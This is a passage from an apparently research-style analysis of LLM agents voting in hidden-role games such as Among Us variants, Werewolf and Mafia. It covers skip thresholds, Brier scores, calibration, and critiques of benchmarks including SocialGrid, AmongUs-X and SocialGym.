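The usual argument for skipping, that more evidence will come, is weaker than it seems because new evidence can also help the group after a wrong ejection. Suppose five players are alive and have no evidence. If they eject someone at random and are wrong, the next meeting will have three players, and new evidence will make that vote right, say, half the time. Voting now therefore wins 20% + 80% × 50% = 60% of the time. If they skip, they can wait for two more kills before using their single remaining vote. Skipping is better only if the extra evidence from the second kill raises that vote's accuracy above 60%.

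Brand's results for a game with a detective support this. The detective checks one player each round, so the group steadily gains information, which the innocent players share through encrypted messages. Even so, in every case Brand computed, the best choice was to vote when the number of players was odd and skip when it was even, except when the group was already certain to win. Brand expects the pattern to hold in general but has not proved it.

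Waiting can do much less harm in games based on Among Us, because there isn't always a kill between meetings. SocialGrid holds a vote every 200 steps, as well as after a player reports a body or presses the emergency button. If nobody dies between two votes, skipping the first with an odd number of players alive gives the players more time to watch one another without putting them at a disadvantage.

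### Winning by finishing tasks

Crewmates who can win by finishing their tasks have another reason to skip. Suppose they have nearly finished and would win 80% of the time after a skip. Ejecting the only deceiver would win the game immediately, so *G* is 20 percentage points. Ejecting a crewmate would bring the deceiver closer to winning and reduce the crewmates' chance to 50%, so *L* is 30 points. The threshold is therefore 60%.

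The threshold is much lower if the tasks are far from finished and time is running out. If the crewmates would win 10% of the time after a skip and 5% after a wrong ejection, *G* is 90 points and *L* is 5, and they should accuse anyone they think is more than about 5% likely to be the deceiver. SocialGrid's crewmates were often in this position. They won only about 7% of their league games, which Shindo and colleagues put down mainly to their failure to finish their tasks in time.

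## Telling a cautious model from a poor detector

A voting record shows that a player skipped, but not how strongly the player suspected anyone. Suppose White and Black both skip. White gives its main suspect a 30% chance of being the deceiver, while Black gives the same suspect an 80% chance. White skips because it has no strong suspect, perhaps because it missed the clues, while Black has one but requires more certainty before voting.

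Researchers can tell a cautious model from a poor detector by asking each player, just before the vote, how likely it thinks each of the others is to be a deceiver. They can compare the answers with the true roles to measure how well the player detects deceivers, and with its votes to measure how much suspicion it needs before it accuses someone. Over many meetings, they can estimate a model's voting threshold as the level of suspicion at which it skips half the time. They should do this separately for each number of living players, because the best threshold changes as the group shrinks.

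### How AmongUs-X collects beliefs

In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor asks for each living player's beliefs twice per meeting, once before anyone speaks and again after the last round of discussion, right before the vote. Each time, the player gives a separate probability that each other player is an impostor, and these don't have to add up to 1. The player also gives its voting intention, a set of probabilities that covers every living player and Skip and adds up to 1.

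The software collects these numbers in two ways. It asks the model to state them in writing, and it also reads them from the probabilities of the model's next token. For the token method, it asks whether a particular player is the impostor, adds up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes", "Y" and similar tokens, does the same for "No", and calculates:

belief = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the "Yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.30 and the "No" tokens 0.50, the belief is 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375. A similar one-token question gives the voting intention. The companies behind the closed models don't release token probabilities, so Mirakhor could use this method on only 11 of the 21 models.

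The two methods can give different numbers. When each model played against copies of itself, the correlation between stated and token-based beliefs was only 0.34. Stated beliefs were 0.08 higher on average and clustered near 0 and 1. A threshold estimated from stated beliefs is therefore not comparable with one estimated from token probabilities.

Asking a model how strongly it suspects each player, before and after the discussion, helps to explain changes in skipping. Suppose a model's probability of skipping falls from 70% to 20% during a meeting. If its belief that its main suspect is the deceiver rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the discussion gave it a reason to accuse. If that belief stayed at 0.3, the discussion made the model more willing to accuse without making it more suspicious.

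Mirakhor calculates eight measures from the games, including how well crewmates detect impostors and how much impostors reduce suspicion of themselves. None is a voting threshold, although the records contain the beliefs and voting intentions needed to estimate one.

### One detector at four levels of caution

In an invented record of ten meetings, a model states a probability for its main suspect each time. The suspect really is the deceiver in five meetings, where the model's probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. In the other five, where the suspect is innocent, they are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The model's voting record depends on the threshold it applies to these beliefs:

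| Voting threshold | Votes cast | Right | Accuracy of cast votes | Skip rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.35 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The beliefs are the same in every row, so the model is equally good at detecting deceivers throughout. If we plot accuracy against skip rate, the four rows lie on a curve. Changing the model's caution moves it along the curve, while better detection raises the curve.

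Two models' accuracy figures are therefore comparable only at the same skip rate. A model that skips half of these meetings and is right in three of its five votes has 60% accuracy, below the curve's 80% at that skip rate. It votes as often as the model on the curve but is worse at choosing a suspect. A model that votes in eight meetings and is right in seven is above the curve, even though its 87.5% accuracy is lower than the 100% in the top row.

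The best point on the curve depends on the rewards and penalties for voting. Under SocialGrid's voting rewards, the four thresholds score 6.4, 10.25, 9.1 and 5 points. If the penalty for a wrong vote were 9 points instead of 2, the most cautious threshold would score highest.

The earlier Models A and B could be equally good detectors with different thresholds, even though A was right in 28 of 40 votes and B in 45 of 90. To find out, researchers could take the 40 votes in which B was most confident. If 28 of those were right, the two models are equally accurate at that skip rate. If 36 were right, B is the better detector, and if 20 were right, it is the worse one.

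A model may also skip because it understates its suspicions. If the model in the table halved all its probabilities, its highest would be 0.45, and with a threshold of 0.55 it would skip all ten meetings. It would still rank its suspects in the same order, so the curve wouldn't change. To detect this fault, researchers also need to compare the model's probabilities with how often its suspects are the deceiver.

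### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth. If a player states a probability *b* that someone is a deceiver, and *y* is 1 if that person is a deceiver and 0 if not, the error is (*b* − *y*)². The Brier score is the average of these errors, so lower is better. Stating 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 if the suspect is a deceiver and 0.81 if the suspect is innocent. Always stating 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 whatever the truth is.

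The Brier score for the ten meetings is 0.161. Halving all the probabilities would raise it to 0.245 without changing the curve.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the suspects it rates 70% likely to be deceivers, about 70% should be. To measure this, researchers can sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. In each bin, they find the gap between the average prediction and the share of suspects who were deceivers. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

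A well-calibrated model can still be a poor detector. Suppose another model assigns a probability of 0.5 to its main suspect in all ten meetings, and half of these suspects are deceivers. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its probabilities don't distinguish the deceivers from the other suspects. The model always skips if the voting threshold is above 0.5, and otherwise always votes and is right half the time.

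The Brier score takes both qualities into account. If we group predictions by their exact value, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + *q*(1 − *q*)

The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed shares of deceivers. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, *q*. It is high when the model's probabilities separate deceivers from innocent players. The last part is the score a model would get by stating *q* every time.

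For the ten meetings, this gives 0.061 − 0.150 + 0.250 = 0.161. For the model that always states 0.5, it gives 0 − 0 + 0.250 = 0.250. The useful model is worse calibrated, but with only ten meetings, much of its calibration penalty could be due to chance.

### Has AmongUs-X shown that detection is solved?

Mirakhor calculates each crewmate's "detection skill" by averaging the squared errors over the other players and subtracting the result from 1, so a perfect score is 1. The models, playing against copies of themselves, scored between 0.761 (Llama 3.2 3B) and 0.857 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Mirakhor concludes that "detection is solved", pointing out that models with higher detection skill also won more games as crewmates.

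Scores like these look high partly because most players are innocent. A crewmate with four companions, one of them an impostor, could give each a 25% chance of being the impostor without watching the game. Its Brier score would be 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so its detection skill would be about 0.813.

Mirakhor doesn't make this comparison. It is only a rough check, because the share of impostors changes as players die or leave. The table therefore uses three base rates: the rate at the start of the game, the rate after one crewmate's death, and, in the last column, the rates Mirakhor measured across the 11 open models (0.23, 0.20, 0.37 and 0.32).

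| Set-up | Models' detection skill | Always stating the starting rate | Rate after one death | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.883 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.840 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.749 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.767 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.782 |

With one impostor, the models do better in every version than a player who always states the base rate. Their error is 31% lower in the smaller group and 27% lower in the larger one. They have help from the software, which marks some false claims as lies.

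With two impostors, the models have almost no advantage over the player who states the starting rate. Their error is 5% higher than that player's in the smaller group and 1% higher in the larger one. They lead only in the version after a death in the larger group, by 0.016.

The drop in detection skill from about 0.87 to 0.75 removes the models' whole advantage over the base rate, though Mirakhor calls it modest. Mirakhor attributes the crewmates' lower win rate against two impostors to the impostors covering for each other. That may well be the cause, since it would also make the impostors harder to detect.

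These are averages over 21 models. A player who stated the starting rate in equal numbers of games of each type would score about 0.798. Four models, all open, scored lower, including Qwen3 32B at 0.797. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an error about 29% lower than that player's. The strongest models can therefore detect impostors to some extent but are far from solving the problem.

A model with badly calibrated probabilities may do no better than the base rate and still rank its suspects usefully. A curve of accuracy against skip rate would show whether its ranking is useful.

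### Two very different calibration results

Mirakhor also checked the crewmates' calibration after discussion, using 15 bins. When different models played against each other, the expected calibration error was only 0.009 for stated beliefs and 0.012 for token-based ones. Mirakhor concludes from this that the models' stated beliefs faithfully reflect their underlying beliefs.

However, a model could achieve a low calibration error in these games without any skill at detection, because only about 2% to 6% of the predictions concerned an impostor. At a base rate of 2.2%, a model that always answered 0 would have a calibration error of 0.022, and one that always answered 0.022 would have no error.

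The base rate is also hard to explain, because in all four set-ups at least one in five of a crewmate's companions should be an impostor for as long as the game continues. The number of stated predictions is strange too, at about 4.2 million from 6,798 games, or more than 600 per game, compared with about 60 per game when the open models played against themselves. The text gives a Brier score of about 0.19 for these games, but the highest score for any model in the calibration table is 0.033. The calibration data probably include many entries that are not beliefs about possible suspects, so the low errors are weak evidence.

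The games in which each model played against itself have more plausible base rates but much worse calibration, with an error of 0.106 for stated beliefs and 0.273 for token-based ones. Mirakhor attributes this to the smaller number of predictions, but that can't account for the errors. If a model made 8,000 predictions spread evenly over 15 bins, chance would typically move the result in each bin by no more than about 2 percentage points. Predictions from the same meeting are related, which makes chance errors larger, but hardly large enough to explain an error of 27 points.

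Among the open models, stated beliefs were worse calibrated with two impostors (errors of 0.174 and 0.145) than with one (0.094 and 0.071). Calibration also differed widely between models. GPT-5.4 Mini had an error of 0.017, so researchers could use its stated probabilities almost as they are to estimate a threshold. Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.182, so researchers would need to correct its probabilities first. One way is to replace each stated probability with the share of suspects given similar probabilities who really were impostors, measured in a separate set of games.

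### Trust scores in SocialGrid

SocialGrid uses the opposite scale. At each vote, a player gives every other living player a trust score from 0 (definitely an impostor) to 1 (definitely a crewmate), with 0.5 for uncertainty. Shindo and colleagues subtract the trust score from 1 to get the probability that the player is an impostor, then calculate a Brier score. A crewmate that gives an impostor a trust score of 0.9 has an error of (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81.

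When GPT-OSS-120B played the impostors, most of the crewmate models had Brier scores close to 0.33, which is what a player who picked trust scores at random between 0 and 1 would get on average. Shindo and colleagues use this as their random baseline, but it is easy to beat. Answering 0.5 for everyone would score 0.25, and a crewmate in a full group of seven who gave each companion a one-third chance of being an impostor would score 0.22. Most of the models would therefore have done better by saying they were uncertain about everyone.

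The models' trust scores also changed by about 0.33 on average from one vote to the next, which is again what random numbers would produce. The answers may not have been random, because a model that switched between confident opinions could produce the same average change. Either way, a threshold estimated from such unstable scores would mean little.

Across the league games, impostors received an average trust score of 0.532, and about a third of their scores were 0.7 or higher. We need the crewmates' average to tell whether the models could detect impostors. A crewmate average of 0.8 would show some ability to tell the two roles apart, while one of about 0.53 would not.

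The votes followed the trust scores to some extent. When a crewmate gave at least one impostor a score of 0.7 or more, it named an impostor in 33.4% of its votes, compared with 43.1% of all votes in that analysis. But the model gives its trust scores in the same reply as its vote, so it may pick scores that justify a vote it has already chosen. Asking for beliefs in a separate reply, as AmongUs-X does, reduces this problem, although the question may still influence the later vote.

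### Votes and role guesses in WereBench

The separate tests of votes and role guesses in *Beyond Survival* use WereBench, a dataset drawn from more than 80 televised games of Werewolf played by people. The researchers reconstruct what was publicly known at a given moment, show it to a model, and put the model in the position of the best player on the winning side. They check whether the model votes for the same target as that player did and compare its role guesses with the true roles, but they don't ask it for probabilities.

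Across the 15 models, those that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of about 0.72. There were some large exceptions, however:

| Model | Agreement with the best player's vote | Accuracy in guessing the opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.364 | 0.496 |

DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human player's vote far more often than GPT-5-nano did, but was worse at working out who was on the other side. Judged by votes alone, DeepSeek-R1 would wrongly seem the better detector.

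Agreement with a skilled player is also different from accuracy. If the player voted for someone on their own side as part of a plan, a model that named a real opponent would get no credit. The role guesses avoid this problem, but they are lists of names, so a suspect whom the model is almost sure about counts the same as one it barely suspects. WereBench can therefore show that a model detects opponents better than its votes suggest, but not how suspicious it must be before it votes.

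## Comparing how often models skip, accuse and get it right

Researchers who compare models in hidden-role games usually report who won or how often the votes were right, but seldom how often each model skipped. The comparisons date from 2025 and 2026, and the newest models in them, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were available in the first half of 2026.

### Claims about play styles

Among AIs is a benchmark in which models play Among Us against one another. 4Wall AI, a company that builds games for training and testing AI, made it. Product Hunt's *Among AIs* (2025) lists the launch date as September 20, 2025. Before the launch, shreyk0 described it in *Games* as a live arena where models solve tasks, vote out the impostor or do both.

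The makers say in their Product Hunt launch statement that models have stable "social styles", with some leading while others follow the herd, and some playing safely while others do harm. They also mention scapegoating and "reckless confidence" as failures that show up in play. The statement doesn't include skip rates, accuracy figures, the number of games or which model has which style. It supports the claim that the makers saw consistent differences between models, but not that any particular model is cautious.

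Reckless confidence could also mean either a low voting threshold or exaggerated suspicions, and the statement gives no beliefs that would show which.

Foaster.ai ran a Werewolf benchmark with seven models. According to The Decoder, it called GPT-oss-120B hesitant and defensive, and found that Kimi-K2 took wild risks. GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games and GPT-oss-120B won 15%. Under the rules in Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, the player with the most votes leaves and a mayor breaks ties, so each day ends with a removal even if the players are hesitant. "Hesitant" describes how the model talked and played, not how often it skipped.

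Such a label may not carry over to another game either. GPT-oss-120B came last in Foaster's ranking, but it was the most successful of six models playing crewmates in SocialGrid. It faced different opponents in the two games, and SocialGrid's players never had to talk.

### How accurate the votes were

Three studies from 2026 give figures for each model:

| | SocialGrid | SocialGym's Werewolf | AmongUs-X |
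|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 | 2026 | June 2026 |
| Models | 6 open models | 3 closed, 7 open | 10 closed, 11 open |
| Players | 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 4 villagers, 2 werewolves | 4 or 5 crewmates, 1 or 2 impostors |
| Discussion | None | Yes | Three rounds |
| Declining to name anyone | Skip | Abstention, by taking no action | Skip |
| Amount of data | 64,184 crewmate votes | 270 games, 2,082 votes | 8,718 games |
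| Main result for the majority side | Accuracy of cast votes | Accuracy of cast votes | Win rate and accuracy of beliefs |

In the SocialGrid league, one model played all five crewmates and another played both impostors. Software suggested the best route for each player, so that poor navigation wouldn't hide good social reasoning. Accuracy averaged 29.9% across the 36 pairings, six of which matched a model against itself. Shindo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was the most accurate at 32% and Gemma 3 27B the least at 26%.

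The models cast more than 10,000 votes each on average, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a six-point gap. But without skip rates, it is unclear whether Llama 3.1 judged the players better or only voted when the choice was easier.

Larger models did not consistently vote more accurately. The six models ranged from 14 to 120 billion parameters, and all scored near or below the fixed chance level of 33%. In a separate test, Shindo and colleagues increased the number of rooms on the map from 4 to 16. The models got worse at finding their way and finishing tasks, but their voting accuracy stayed at about 33%.

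The results were far better in SocialGym's Werewolf, where players could talk. Each model played the whole village in 27 games, against werewolves run by each of the nine other models in turn.

| Model | Village votes | Votes for a werewolf | Chance level | First-day votes | First-day accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 151 | 77% | 39% | 108 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 149 | 76% | 41% | 108 | 72% |
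| GPT-4o-mini | 149 | 67% | 42% | 100 | 67% |
| Gemma3-27B | 147 | 65% | 41% | 108 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 137 | 63% | 40% | 106 | 59% |
| Gemma3-12B | 160 | 59% | 40% | 100 | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 119 | 37% | 43% | 91 | 45% |
| Gemma3-4B | 137 | 36% | 42% | 100 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 120 | 35% | 43% | 82 | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 125 | 16% | 43% | 84 | 20% |

Six models were clearly better than chance. The other four, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, were not, and Qwen3-1.7B was well below chance. The gap between the top and bottom models may be slightly exaggerated because no model played against itself. GPT-5-mini's villagers never had to face GPT-5-mini's werewolves, and Qwen3-1.7B's villagers never met Qwen3-1.7B's werewolves, which often voted for their own partners.

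The ranking also depends on the game. In Insider, one player, the Insider, secretly knows the word that the group is trying to guess, and the group then votes on who that player is. Qwen3-1.7B named the right player in 75% of its votes and GPT-5-mini in only 27%, where chance is 25%. Qwen3-1.7B was more accurate partly because it asked such poor questions that the Insider usually had to say the word, which gave that player away. GPT-5-mini's players tended to find the word together, so a correct guess didn't reveal who had known it.

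Of the ten models, only GPT-4o did reliably better than chance in all six of SocialGym's hidden-role games. GPT-5-mini missed only in Insider.

### How often villagers abstained

He and colleagues count votes, not abstentions, but their first-day counts put an upper limit on how often each model abstained that day. With four village seats in each of 27 games, a model could cast at most 108 votes on the first day. GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma3-27B each cast 108, so every villager they controlled was alive and none abstained.

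The other models cast fewer votes. Qwen2.5-3B cast 82 of 108 possible votes, so 26 (24%) are missing. The missing share is 22% for Qwen3-1.7B, 16% for Qwen3-4B, 7% each for GPT-4o-mini, Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-4B, and 2% for Qwen3-32B.

These percentages are upper limits on how often models chose to skip, because a vote may also be missing if the player died on the first night or the software couldn't read the model's reply. The village has a Witch who can save the werewolves' victim that night, so a weak model that uses her badly will have fewer voters the next day without being any more cautious.

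Even so, the limits are useful for the strongest models. On the first day, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o voted at every opportunity and were right more than 70% of the time, so their accuracy didn't come from abstaining when they were unsure.

### Winning as a crewmate in AmongUs-X

In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor first had each of the 21 models play against copies of itself. Each open model played 120 games and each closed model 60, split equally among the four set-ups. The table gives the crewmates' win rate for each model with a 95% Wilson interval, which treats the games as independent. Detection skill is the measure described in the previous section.

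| Model | Crew wins | Win rate | 95% interval | Detection skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 87% | 76–93% | 0.857 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 104 of 120 | 87% | 79–92% | 0.854 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 101 of 120 | 84% | 77–90% | 0.854 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 101 of 120 | 84% | 77–90% | 0.815 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 Thinking | 50 of 60 | 83% | 72–91% | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 of 120 | 83% | 75–88% | 0.834 |
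| GPT-5.4 Mini | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68–88% | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68–88% | 0.836 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 of 60 | 78% | 66–87% | 0.827 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94 of 120 | 78% | 70–85% | 0.797 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92 of 120 | 77% | 68–83% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini Reasoning | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63–84% | 0.856 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63–84% | 0.818 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 90 of 120 | 75% | 67–82% | 0.814 |
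| GPT-5.4 Nano | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63–84% | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano Reasoning | 44 of 60 | 73% | 61–83% | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 of 120 | 67% | 58–74% | 0.786 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 78 of 120 | 65% | 56–73% | 0.777 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 of 60 | 63% | 51–74% | 0.824 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75 of 120 | 63% | 54–71% | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48 of 120 | 40% | 32–49% | 0.761 |

Most of the intervals overlap, so the order in the middle of the table means little. Llama 3.2 3B is clearly worse than nearly all the others.

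The set-up made more difference than the choice of model. With one impostor, crewmates won 94% of games in the smaller group and 92% in the larger one. With two impostors, they won 46% in the smaller group and 65% in the larger one. Every model played the same mix of set-ups, so this doesn't favour any of them, but a closed model's result depends heavily on only 30 games with two impostors.

Mirakhor concludes from the 6,798 games between different models that crewmates won almost entirely through ejections, not by finishing their tasks. Across the 20 models in those games, a rating based on crew win rates correlated at 0.81 with detection skill and at 0.83 with consensus, which measures how far the crewmates' voting intentions agree.

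The link with detection is weaker under two other rating methods, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, which account for the strength of each model's opponents. The correlation falls to 0.44 with Bradley–Terry and 0.48 with TrueSkill. With 20 models, a correlation must be about 0.44 to pass the usual test for statistical significance, so both results only just reach it.

The consensus measure doesn't show whether the winning models accused more readily, because it treats Skip as another target. Five crewmates who all intend to skip get the same perfect consensus score as five who all intend to vote for the impostor.

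Mirakhor reports a skip rate of 37.3% in a test of the discussion format used in the benchmark. This is a single figure, so it can't be used to compare models. The format also pushes players to decide, because in the last round they are each asked to state decisively how they will vote.

### Is GPT-5.4 more cautious than its smaller version?

GPT-5.4's crewmates won 63% of their games and GPT-5.4 Mini's won 80%, even though their detection skill was similar, at 0.824 and 0.845. This may be because GPT-5.4 suspected the right players but skipped too often. The impostors would then have survived more meetings and had more time to kill.

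The difference may just be luck, though. The two intervals overlap between 68% and 74%. That doesn't rule out a real difference, but a 95% interval for the gap itself runs from about 1 to 32 percentage points, which barely excludes zero. The 21 models also form 210 possible pairs, and some of them will probably differ by this much by chance.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini also differ more in detection skill than they seem to. GPT-5.4's error was about 13% lower than that of a player who always stated the starting rate, and GPT-5.4 Mini's was about 23% lower. Better detection could therefore explain some of GPT-5.4 Mini's extra wins.

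GPT-5.4's crewmates also had a harder opponent, since they were playing against GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 was the impostor, the crewmates' suspicion of it rose by an average of 2 percentage points during a discussion, compared with almost 8 for GPT-5.4 Mini. A model that is good at both roles can have a low crew win rate in games against itself because its crewmates face a good liar.

Games between different models would help distinguish between these explanations, but Mirakhor left GPT-5.4 out of them because of the cost. Without GPT-5.4's skip rate, or the probability it gave to Skip when it strongly suspected someone, caution is only a guess at the explanation. Results from the other versions of GPT-5.4 don't support this guess. GPT-5.4 Mini Reasoning had the highest detection skill of the five, but won fewer games than GPT-5.4 Mini.

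### Why the studies disagree

Models did no better than chance at finding a deceiver in SocialGrid, while the best ones in SocialGym's Werewolf were right three times out of four. Stronger models alone don't explain the difference, because Gemma 3 27B took part in both studies and named a deceiver in 65% of its votes in Werewolf but only 26% in SocialGrid.

Discussion explains much of the gap. When He et al. repeated the same 270 games of Werewolf without discussion, the accuracy of villagers other than the Seer fell from 53% to 40%, which is about chance, and the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. The win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers fell from 96% to 30%.

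Those villagers had almost no evidence, however, because on the first day an ordinary villager who can't talk knows only who died in the night. SocialGrid's crewmates could watch the other players move about and do tasks, which gave them some evidence. Their low accuracy is therefore a worse result than the villagers' 40%, although how much worse depends on how often an impostor did something revealing in front of a witness.

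The games also give players different kinds of help. Werewolf's villagers can use what the Seer discovers. Besides providing notes about false claims, AmongUs-X marks any murder a player witnessed as confirmed and assigns each speaker a role in the debate, such as "Prosecutor" for a player with eyewitness evidence. SocialGrid's software helps players find their way but gives them no information about who is lying. The players with the most help did best, but nobody has tested each kind of help with the same models in the same game, so the size of each effect is unknown.

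Model strength matters within a study, as the SocialGym table shows, but it is less useful for comparing studies because most of the models are different. SocialGrid tested only open models, while the two best voters in SocialGym were closed. GPT-5-mini might have done well in SocialGrid too.

The studies measure different things. Crewmates won 74% of their games in AmongUs-X and far fewer in SocialGrid, where they lost mainly because they left tasks unfinished. The difference in win rates is therefore weak evidence about voting. In SocialGrid, Llama 3.1 70B voted most accurately but won only about 5% of its games as the crew, while GPT-OSS-120B won 17% to 19%.

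Qwen3 32B's results show how much the measure matters. In SocialGym, 63% of its village votes named a werewolf, well above the chance level of 40%. In AmongUs-X, its detection skill was no better than the base rate. The games differ, but the model could have been equally good at finding deceivers in both, because detection skill also penalizes poorly calibrated probabilities.

In games without a map or tasks, the models that are best at detecting impostors also may not be the ones that win most. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu tested nine models in 90,720 four-player games. Three players receive the same word and the impostor receives a related one. They all describe their words and then vote. Models that were better at identifying the impostor tended to have better results, but the correlation of 0.61 could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

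### Are models that skip more also more accurate?

To compare models on both skipping and accuracy, researchers need a skip rate and an accuracy figure for each model from the same games. None of the three studies gives both. SocialGym comes closest, because the number of missing first-day votes is at least related to how often each model abstained.

In SocialGym, the models with more missing votes were less accurate when they did vote. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between missing votes and first-day accuracy was about −0.86. The three models with no missing votes were right 60% to 73% of the time, compared with 20% to 45% for the three with the most.

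This is the opposite of what one would expect if careful models voted less often but more accurately. It doesn't mean that abstaining makes a model less accurate, though. Weak models lose more players during the night and send more unreadable replies, and they are also worse at finding werewolves. That could produce the whole correlation without any deliberate abstention.

The same pattern could appear even if skipping helped every model. Suppose models skip when their confidence is low. A strong model's confidence is high in most meetings, so it skips only 10% of the time, and 75% of its votes are right. A weak model's confidence is seldom high, so it skips half the time and is right in 50% of its votes. If the weak model had to vote every time, its accuracy would drop to 35%. Skipping raises its accuracy by 15 percentage points, but it still skips more and is less accurate than the strong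 model.

Comparing models therefore can't show how skipping affects any one model. That requires the kind of test described in the previous section, which varies one model's threshold or ranks its votes by confidence.

Finding a general pattern would also require more models. With ten models, a correlation has to be at least 0.63 to pass the usual significance test, and with SocialGrid's six, at least 0.81. A study of this size could easily miss a moderate link between skipping and accuracy.

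### Voting when nobody is hidden

A model's readiness to vote may also depend on what the vote is about. In 2026, the company Emergence AI set up five simulated towns to run for 15 days, each with ten AI agents that could propose rules and vote on them. Four towns used a single model each and the fifth used a mixture. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported that agents run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 cast 332 votes in favour of 58 proposals, with an approval rate of 98%.

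The 98% could be the share of proposals that passed (57 of 58) or the share of individual votes in favour, in which case agents cast about 339 votes, about 7 of them against. Either way, the average proposal received fewer than six votes in favour from a town of ten. If every agent could vote on every proposal, there were 580 chances to vote, and under the second reading the agents used only 58% of them. An approval rate leaves out agents who don't vote, just as the accuracy of cast votes leaves out skips.

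In the towns run by Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, agents agreed on about 55% to 85% of issues, and Angelo reports that the mixed town had the most disagreement. These differences come from one run per model, and the ten agents in a town influenced one another. The towns also had different proposals, so Claude's agents may have agreed because they proposed less controversial rules.

These votes can't be right or wrong the way an accusation can, because there is no hidden fact to check them against. A high approval rate also doesn't mean a model is reluctant to act against other players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for the highest win rate as crew in AmongUs-X, where crewmates won mainly by voting someone out.

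## Finding out why a vote went wrong

A player may vote for an innocent person because it suspects the wrong player, or it may suspect the right one and still vote for someone else. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) built a tool for telling these errors apart in seven-player games of Mafia. After each public message, the software asks every living player whom it suspects, using a copy of that player's conversation so that the question never enters the real game.

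In 30 games between DeepSeek models, majority-side players voted for the top suspect they had reported just before voting in 176 of 204 votes (86%). Random choice would have matched 23.5% of the time. Most wrong votes in those games therefore probably came from wrong beliefs. The link was weaker in another set of DeepSeek games, where 28 of 47 votes (60%) matched.

One player, Gray, was an exception. It correctly reported that Logan was Mafia. It also reported that Bailey was a villager but voted for Bailey anyway, so better detection wouldn't have corrected its vote.

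To find the cause of a wrong vote, researchers need to know what the player had seen, whom the others had already accused, what reason the player gave and whom it suspected. A vote that doesn't match the player's suspicions is not always a mistake. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the actions of Werewolf players with role probabilities from separate software. The two agreed only about 21% of the time. The paper divides the disagreements into harmful mistakes, strategic moves such as bluffs, and justified overrides, in which the model responds to something in the conversation that the software missed.

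### Sorting SocialGrid's votes by their reasons

In SocialGrid, each ballot comes with a written "thought". Shindo and colleagues searched the thoughts behind 64,184 crewmate votes for certain words, which they chose by counting common phrases and checking which ones accompanied correct votes. The last column below applies SocialGrid's rewards of 3 points for a correct vote and −2 for a wrong one.

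| Category | Typical words | Share of votes | Accuracy | Average points per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence scarcity | "no evidence", "arbitrary", "equal trust" | 15.7% | 32.8% | −0.36 |
| Weak heuristics | "erratic", "stationary", "loop", "near body" | 62.8% | 43.9% | 0.20 |
| Strong evidence | "kill", "vent", "saw" | 12.5% | 48.2% | 0.41 |
| Other | None of these | 9.0% | 31.5% | −0.43 |
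| Over-trust | Trust score of 0.7 or more for an impostor | 46.7% | 33.4% | −0.33 |

The first four categories add up to 100%. Over-trust depends on the trust scores rather than the wording, so it overlaps with the others. For example, a crewmate can call one player erratic and trust an impostor in the same reply.

Sorting by keywords is crude. A crewmate who watched a murder should be right almost every time, but the votes with "strong evidence" were right less than half the time. A search for "kill" may pick up a thought that nobody has seen a kill, and "saw" fits any observation at all. Shindo and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 40.2% in one place and 43.1% in another, while the four categories give a combined figure of 41.6%, so differences of a few points between categories mean little.

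### Voting without evidence

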